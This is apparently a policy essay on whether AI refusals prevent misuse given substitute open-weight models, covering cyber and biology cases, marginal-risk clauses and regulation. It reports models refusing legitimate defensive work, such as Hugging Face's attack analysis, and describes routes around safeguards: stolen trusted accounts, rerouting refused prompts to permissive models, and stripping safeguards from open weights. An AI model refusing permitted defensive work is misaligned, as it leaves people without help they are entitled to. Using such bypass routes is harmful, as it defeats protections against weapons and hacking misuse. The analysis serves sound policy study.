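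OpenAI already had a programme for cyber defenders called Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that it expanded in August into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, without its system-level hacking safeguards. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can confirm that an exploit works and do more advanced research. In one example from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, GPT-5.6-Cyber fulfilled a request for code to defeat a computer's built-in protection, while the Blue tier's model and the ordinary version refused it. OpenAI therefore allows more dangerous requests only from customers it trusts more.

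It is less clear how much an attacker loses by not having Astra. Finance.ua reports that, in OpenAI's own results, Astra without its safeguards scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an open-weight model matched GPT-5.6 Sol, withholding Astra would reduce an attacker's success on this kind of task by a little under 30%. That is useful but much smaller than the sixfold reduction in the invented example. On tasks that only Astra can solve, however, its refusal would stop the attacker completely.

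Substitutes can already carry out some parts of an attack, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Finding unreported flaws is harder, and OpenAI's newer models seem to be better at it. On 5 November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes as an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research in scope. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays OpenAI's claims that the model found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and does better than Astra on most hacking tasks, even those Astra doesn't refuse. It also reports that a search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million and produced 948 results, though the outlets it cites disagree on whether these were working exploits or patches for potential issues.

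Two months after Astra's release, OpenAI had kept the restriction and added a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, under the same restriction. At first, only some Daybreak Red customers could use it, and they had to meet extra identity and account-security requirements. Those requirements matter more as the programme grows. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and an attacker who steals one of the more privileged accounts gets past the refusals without a jailbreak.

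No public evidence shows how many attackers the restriction has stopped. In July, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models. If they match Astra's hacking ability after the same lag, attackers would have that ability between January and April 2027, though the lag may not hold after a large jump in ability.

### What restrictions cost defenders

Defenders complain that refusals hinder their work. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's Talos security team, that increasingly restrictive models slow the response to attacks in progress, while attackers face no such limits. Some researchers quoted by The Vanguard USA's sources say that even Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

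But defenders can use substitutes too. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Claude Opus and Fable refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted exploit. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation* reports that Hugging Face then used open-weight models for the investigation. Begeek describes other security researchers switching to open-weight models, some because of refusals. Paolo Stagno of CrowdFense uses them because he doesn't want details of sensitive flaws to leave his own machines.

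The four-step calculation applies to defenders as well. If a substitute can do a task, refusing the task inconveniences defenders somewhat and hardly hinders attackers. If no substitute can do it, refusing deprives attackers and defenders of the same ability, and the developer can give defenders an advantage only by identifying them and granting them access. Saxe's objection is therefore strongest against refusing easy tasks to everyone, and weakest against restricting a new ability while giving defenders access quickly.

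### Biology, where the hard step may not be information

In biology, a frontier model might not help much with the hardest step even if it refused nothing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured the effect of something close to an unguarded frontier model.

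Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help a little with some of the work. In cell culture (growing living cells in the laboratory), 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

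Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The models also made mistakes that novices struggled to catch. In a task that involved choosing DNA fragments, people with models requested their materials sooner than people without them, but chose the right ones about as often. On cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, people who used the models more didn't do better.

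The trial can't rule out a substantial effect on finishing the whole sequence. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the lower rates they actually observed, they would have detected a doubling of the odds only 36% of the time. The models are also old, and newer tools make fewer errors in the kind of DNA design that many participants failed at. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case. However, the trial was easier than a real project in other respects, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and its materials.

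Suppose that step 4 in the four-step example requires hands-on skill, and that an unguarded frontier model raises the chance of success there by a factor of 1.4, from 0.1 to 0.14. The attacker then succeeds 11.4% of the time with the unguarded model and 8.1% with the guarded one. Refusing step 4 prevents about three successes in every 100 attempts, compared with about 41 in the original example, because even the unguarded frontier model doesn't help much with this step.

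For steps like that, physical controls are likely to be more effective than refusals. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend closer oversight of critical points such as orders for synthetic DNA, which suppliers can screen regardless of which model the customer used. They recommend this in addition to model safeguards.

Trained scientists already have the practical skills the novices lacked, so a model's information may help them more. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of working scientists using Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic said it could not claim that they intended harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The same information could also help develop a vaccine.

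One of these scientists was planning research on how a dangerous animal virus adapts to mammals. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, reports that Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher from using its more capable models. The researcher continued for several weeks with weaker Claude models, which helped with planning, data analysis and writing over thousands of messages. The classifiers guarded the strongest models as intended, but much of the help the researcher wanted probably looked like ordinary science. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how useful the weaker models were.

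In another case, a request reached Claude through an intermediary platform that automatically rerouted refused prompts to other companies' more permissive models. This is clearer evidence than the hacking and propaganda cases that refusals divert requests to other models, though the published accounts don't show whether those models gave useful answers.

None of the five cases involved Anthropic's newest models. BusinessToday's *Claude AI was used in five cases linked to potential bioweapons research* reports that, according to the company, the safeguards on the older models mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known weapons. The newest models restrict a much wider range of biological questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses. This may well make a skilled misuser's work harder, but it also means refusing more steps that look harmless, including when scientists have ordinary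 reasons to ask about them.

### Finding the bottleneck in advance

A developer can guard the hardest step only if it knows which step that is, and the laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that it would. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the people without models and 27% of those with them would complete the core tasks. The second figure was several times too high. The researchers expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices without models managed it. The other two core tasks were much harder than expected. A developer that had relied on these expectations might have guarded the wrong step.

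New combinations of tools also make it harder to predict which steps safeguards will control. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from an industry body, warns that a general model and a specialised biological tool may together have abilities that aren't apparent when developers test each one alone. A step that looks like a bottleneck for each one may therefore not be a bottleneck when they are used together.

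In the four-step example, a developer that guesses wrong and refuses step 3 instead of step 4 leaves the attacker with a 27% chance of success instead of 8%. A cautious developer could refuse both steps, which would lower the attacker's chance to 4.5%. It would then be refusing step 3 mainly as insurance against a wrong guess, and if step 3 looks harmless, it would also turn away honest users.

### Steps that depend on one another

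The steps of a real attack are rarely independent, because the same people tend to do well at all of them. Suppose one attacker in ten is an expert who completes every step with a substitute, and the other nine never complete step 4. The group's average success rates can still match the first row of the table, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. But 10% of the attackers succeed with a substitute alone, nearly three times the 3.6% found by multiplying those averages. Letting the guarded model help with steps 1 to 3 changes nothing, because the experts don't need it and the novices still fail at step 4. Refusing to help with step 4 therefore protects only against the novices, which the average success rates don't show.

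Work on one step can also make the next one easier. If a better plan from the guarded model at step 3 doubled the substitute's chance at step 4, from 0.1 to 0.2, the attacker's overall success would rise from 8.1% to 16.2%. The safeguard at step 4 would be less effective even though the guarded model had answered no harmful requests. A developer that only tests whether its model refuses the last step would miss this. It would have to test whether the model's help with earlier steps lets a weaker model finish the project.

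An attacker can sometimes avoid the hard step. The FortiGate intruders left well-defended networks for ones with weak passwords, where they needed no exploit. Guarding the hard step protects the targets that an attacker can reach only through it, so it helps a well-run power company more than a small business with an exposed login page.

### Abuse without a bottleneck

For some misuse, a substitute model can do every step. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a 293-day study by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys of open models running on publicly reachable computers. The researchers found thousands of these models, including hundreds whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. They could read the standing instructions that set the model's behaviour in about a quarter of them, and judged that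 7.5% of those instructions could enable harm. Criminals could take over these computers to produce spam, phishing messages or disinformation at someone else's expense. The study didn't measure how often criminals misuse these models, but it leaves little doubt that a fraudster can find one to write scam emails.

Suppose a fraud requires four steps, and a substitute model has a 90% chance of completing each one, while a frontier model without safeguards has a 95% chance. The substitute would complete 66% of frauds and the frontier model 81%. Even if the frontier model refused every request, a fraudster who switched to the substitute would succeed only about a fifth less often, and that reduction would shrink as substitutes improved.

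Saxe's argument is mostly right for this kind of abuse, although refusals can still deter people who won't bother to look for another model. A developer also loses little by refusing fraud requests, because few honest customers need scam emails.

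## How developers and governments account for other models

Whether a refusal prevents harm depends partly on what other models will do, and some developers now account for this in their safety rules. They use marginal risk, the test that Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024 for open-weight releases. OpenAI has since applied the idea to how strongly it should guard its closed models.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

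In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The "Critical" level, which OpenAI later gave Astra, covers threats with no ready precedent.

In a section headed "Marginal risk", OpenAI says it could adjust the safeguards it requires in a capability area if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It expects that such a release could raise the risk for everyone and leave less for its own safeguards to prevent. OpenAI promises to make the change only if it "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", to announce it publicly, to stay "more protective than the other AI developer", and to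 share evidence that it is doing so. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause within a day of its publication.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a rival only requires it to do slightly better than that rival. If the rival's safeguards stop 30% of misuse attempts, OpenAI could go from stopping 95% to stopping 31% and still keep its promise. The main limit is therefore the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. That condition is easy to meet when attackers can already freely use an equally good model, because weaker refusals then add little risk.

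OpenAI judges whether its own model is dangerous without considering rivals' models. In biology, it assesses how much the model helps a novice compared with "tools available in 2021", so the comparison stays the same however many capable models other companies release. Later, when a group of OpenAI's leaders judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient, it considers which other companies' models have crossed the same threshold and how well those companies seem to guard them.

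It isn't clear which releases would trigger the clause. GLM-5.3 has turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, but OpenAI's High level for hacking requires a model to automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or to automate both finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. An open-weight model that automates only finding or only exploiting flaws might not count, even though it helps attackers.

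OpenAI's more recent changes have mostly strengthened its safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. It was also adding stronger monitoring and introducing safeguards earlier in development. Two weeks later, it classified Astra under the existing framework and said the model needed stronger safeguards.

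Anthropic also took competitors into account when deciding whether to stop developing a model. It had promised to pause if it lacked adequate protections, but dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the main justification as a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on every frontier developer, and if Anthropic slowed down alone, less careful companies could take the lead. Anthropic argues in the policy that developers with "the weakest protections would set the pace" in that case, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors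 are blazing ahead".

Another reason for the change, GovAI reports, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly protections or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but had let people believe it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

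Anthropic's argument applies better to pauses than to refusals. A company that stops developing may lose its place at the frontier and any influence that comes with it, while one that refuses dangerous biology questions loses some customers and computing power but can keep developing at full speed. Anthropic has tightened the biology safeguards on its newest models, although weaker models are available elsewhere.

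### When every company uses the others as its baseline

Marginal risk can mislead when several companies each measure it against the others' models. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and attackers use whichever one is unguarded. The figures in the table are invented.

| Companies whose model is unguarded | Harmful incidents a year | Added by the last company to drop its safeguards |
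|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – |
| One | 40 | 30 |
| Two | 42 | 2 |
| Three | 44 | 2 |

The first unguarded model does most of the damage because every attacker can switch to it. The others add a little convenience.

Now suppose each company's baseline assumes that the other two will leave their models unguarded. Each calculates that dropping its own safeguards would add two incidents, from 42 to 44, and so passes a test that allows up to five added incidents. If all three drop their safeguards, they add 34 incidents in total. The three assessments count only six of these and leave out the other 28. Each company's arithmetic is correct, but each treated the others' decisions as fixed when the others were reasoning in the same way.

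A company can correctly argue that its own restraint changes little if the other two models are unguarded and will stay so. In that case, keeping its safeguards prevents only two incidents out of 44 and may lose it customers. But the first company to go without safeguards adds 30 incidents to a baseline of 10. It can claim a small effect only by predicting that a competitor will soon do the same. Even if that prediction is right and the competitor follows four months later, going first causes 30 × 4/12 = 10 extra incidents.

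The reply also assumes that competitors will behave the same way whatever the company does, but OpenAI's clause is evidence that they may not. If all three companies had similar clauses and used them, the first to drop its safeguards would give the others a reason to weaken theirs, and the total could rise from 10 towards 44. Each company's safeguards would then prevent more than the 30 incidents that dropping them would cause directly. This gives careful companies a reason to stay careful, but it has no effect on a developer that publishes weights regardless of what others do.

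Total risk can also rise gradually even if no company removes a safeguard. Suppose 10 novices in 100 can complete a harmful task with existing tools, and each new open-weight model raises the number by two. If developers approve any release that adds no more than three to the current number, five releases will pass and the number will double to 20. A limit of five above the original 10 would block the third release, which would raise the number to 16. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the trend and consider whether to change the threshold.

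A fixed baseline also has a drawback. If 10 novices in 100 could succeed when the baseline was set, and an unguarded model has since raised that to 20, a company that still refuses to provide the same help will frustrate its customers and stop hardly anyone. Developers need a fixed baseline to see how far the total risk has risen, and a moving one to judge what their own decision would change. Problems arise when they use only the moving baseline to approve releases.

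The choice of comparison model also matters. Tse and colleagues would match the checks on an open-weight model to how it compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, models level with them would get standardised tests, and models well below them would get lighter treatment. But the best closed models have safeguards, so an open-weight model that equalled GPT-6 Astra would give every attacker with enough hardware the hacking abilities that OpenAI reserves for vetted customers. A better baseline is the strongest model an attacker can already use without safeguards. Tse and colleagues partly compensate for their choice of baseline by recommending lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones.

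Zhang points out that marginal-risk estimates need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. Without one, even developers who agree to assess marginal risk may get results that can't be compared.

### What governments ask for

A government could set a minimum standard that doesn't fall when one company lowers its own. Zhang finds that governments have so far mostly required developers to disclose how they manage weapons and hacking risks, and have rarely required particular safeguards. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to share their risk management practices, and the European Union's AI Act also requires documentation and transparency.

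The EU finished its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. According to Tse and colleagues, the code expects companies that release open-weight models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers on a large scale, to evaluate their models, test them against attackers, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections. Özcan and colleagues note that because such models are difficult to monitor after release, the code puts more weight on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users.

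Someone who modifies a model can become its legal "provider" if the changes significantly affect its abilities or systemic risk. This could apply to a company that retrains an open-weight model and sells it, but it is unlikely to affect a criminal who removes a model's refusals on his own computer.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code (OpenAI, 2026). The company said its Preparedness Framework, which contains the marginal-risk clause, remained the foundation of its approach. But it has also asked for common rules that would make such a clause less necessary. In September, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it called for international standards with "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards" and said that discussions should cover both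 open and closed models.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies don't suffer commercially. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the proposal is mainly about keeping control of AI systems much more intelligent than people. Misuse safeguards raise the same commercial problem, since a company that pays for strong ones competes with others that don't. OpenAI would also gain if common rules placed burdens on cheaper open-weight competitors.

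### Measures that need more than one developer

Several measures could limit the routes around a guarded model, though each leaves something open.

| Measure | Route it narrows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a new model together with weaker ones | Splitting a task between models | Weak models that appear after the test |
| Testing an open-weight model after training it on frontier answers | Training on harmless answers | Better teachers that appear later |
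| Identity checks and trusted access | Spreading requests over many accounts | Other companies' models, local models and stolen accounts |
| Sharing misuse reports between companies | Moving between providers or dividing requests among them | Local models |
| Limits on open releases | Using an undefended substitute | Weights already public and releases from other countries |
| Controls outside models | All of them, at the point where harm would occur | Harm that doesn't pass through a controlled point |

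A developer could test combinations by pairing its new model with the best few open-weight models on tasks that the new model refuses to do in full. The developer might not know how to respond to the result. If the pair succeeds because the guarded model is good at ordinary programming, the developer can prevent the gain only by withholding a skill that its customers pay for. Measuring the gain would still help it decide which tasks to monitor most closely. The test also goes out of date with each stronger open-weight release, so a public body that already tests many companies' models, such as AISI, may be better placed to repeat it.

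Developers of open-weight models can try to measure what an attacker could achieve by retraining them. OpenAI's framework provides for retraining in its tests when the company plans to release a model's weights, and Tse and colleagues recommend simulating the worst case. Retraining on answers from the strongest guarded models as well would cover distillation, though the testers might need permission from those models' developers. Such a test would need a generous margin, since a newer teacher model nearly doubled the gain in the chemistry experiment. Tse and colleagues advise testing again when a developer changes its training data, model architecture, tools or method of release. Their list doesn't include another company's release of a stronger guarded model, although that could change the result just as much.

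Identity checks help a provider link an attacker's accounts and judge the requests together. One possible safeguard OpenAI accepts for High models is "trust-based access", which limits a model to people unlikely to misuse it. The developer of an open-weight model has no customers to check, so Tse and colleagues suggest that the websites distributing the weights should check users and monitor use instead. But they acknowledge that restrictions on an original model often disappear when somebody uploads an altered copy, which lets downloaders avoid the checks.

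Shared misuse reports would make it harder for a banned user to start again with a competitor. Companies wouldn't always have to name the user, because a description of the pieces he requested would let another provider search its own records rather than act only on the reporting company's suspicion. He could still evade this search by varying his requests. Tse and colleagues see another use for such information, since abuse on closed services may show how people misuse comparable downloaded models, which no developer can observe directly.

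Developers can also limit a release without cancelling it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages because the model could help both attackers and defenders. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.ai widened access through its own service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from a framework that Z.ai co-wrote, so it isn't independent. The method is still sensible, because a developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its mind before it publishes the weights.

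Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can limit a model even after it is published, but it doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues report that filtering greatly reduced some models' knowledge of hazardous biology, but that the version applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. Even a well-filtered model can use dangerous information that someone gives it through a search tool. In hacking, it is unclear whether developers can filter out knowledge of attacks without also removing knowledge that defenders need.

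According to Zhang, official bodies in Britain and America have acknowledged that restricting public releases of frontier model weights is among the strongest safeguards available, but they have no clear procedure for deciding when to do it. A restriction in one country would also not stop releases in others. Özcan and colleagues describe the same problem between companies, where one firm can publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

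Controls outside models, such as screening DNA orders and patching software faster, work regardless of which model an attacker uses. Shipping fixes to users sooner after publishing them would protect against every model that can write attacks like those on Firefox, but it wouldn't help with unreported flaws or unmaintained systems.

Tse and colleagues therefore argue that the point at which a release becomes too dangerous depends partly on how well society can absorb the harm. The same model could be acceptable in a country that screens orders and patches quickly but not in one that doesn't. This makes sense for a service that a company can offer country by country, but open weights spread everywhere, so a developer that publishes them has to consider the least prepared countries too.

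### The dispute over open releases

Supporters of open-weight models have a strong case. Defenders can adapt such a model to their own systems, run it on machines that sensitive data can't leave, and keep using it if a closed provider refuses their requests or cuts them off. Security teams can rehearse attacks with the same tools that criminals can download. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims and study the parameters directly, which ordinary access to a closed service doesn't permit. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

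Beyond security, people can adapt open-weight models to languages and professions that the large companies neglect, and smaller firms can build products without paying to train a model from scratch. Open release also spreads power. When a few companies keep the best models closed, they decide who counts as a legitimate defender, and a hospital or researcher they overlook has nowhere else to apply. Bengio and colleagues accept in the 2026 safety report that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. The benefits are hard to measure, and Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of advanced open-weight models.

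Opponents argue that the harms are already visible and can't be undone. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. On hacking, Zhang writes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender must guard against all of them, and that defenders can't yet fully trust AI tools in their most important systems. He cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought the balance might favour attackers, at least in the short term. The polling reflects opinion, which could change if defenders adopt the tools faster than attackers do.

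Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Supporters of openness tend to ask for evidence that a release adds risk before anyone restricts it. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as Zhang quotes him. If he is right, strictly requiring proof of safety would block every powerful open release, while strictly requiring proof of harm would allow any release whose dangers the tests missed.

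The timing of a release is easier to compromise on. Nobody can take back published weights, so waiting is useful when the risk is uncertain. Waiting does little to hinder work that vetted outsiders can do on the developer's service, such as auditing the model or using it to search for security flaws. It hinders people more if they need to alter the model or keep their data on their own machines, because restricted access doesn't meet those needs.

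How much a delay achieves also depends on the task. Another open-weight model that can write scam emails adds almost nothing to what fraudsters can already do, so it rightly counts as harmless under the marginal-risk test. But if a model would be the first without safeguards that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, the test should compare it with the weaker models attackers can use now, not with a similar model that another company is expected to publish next year.
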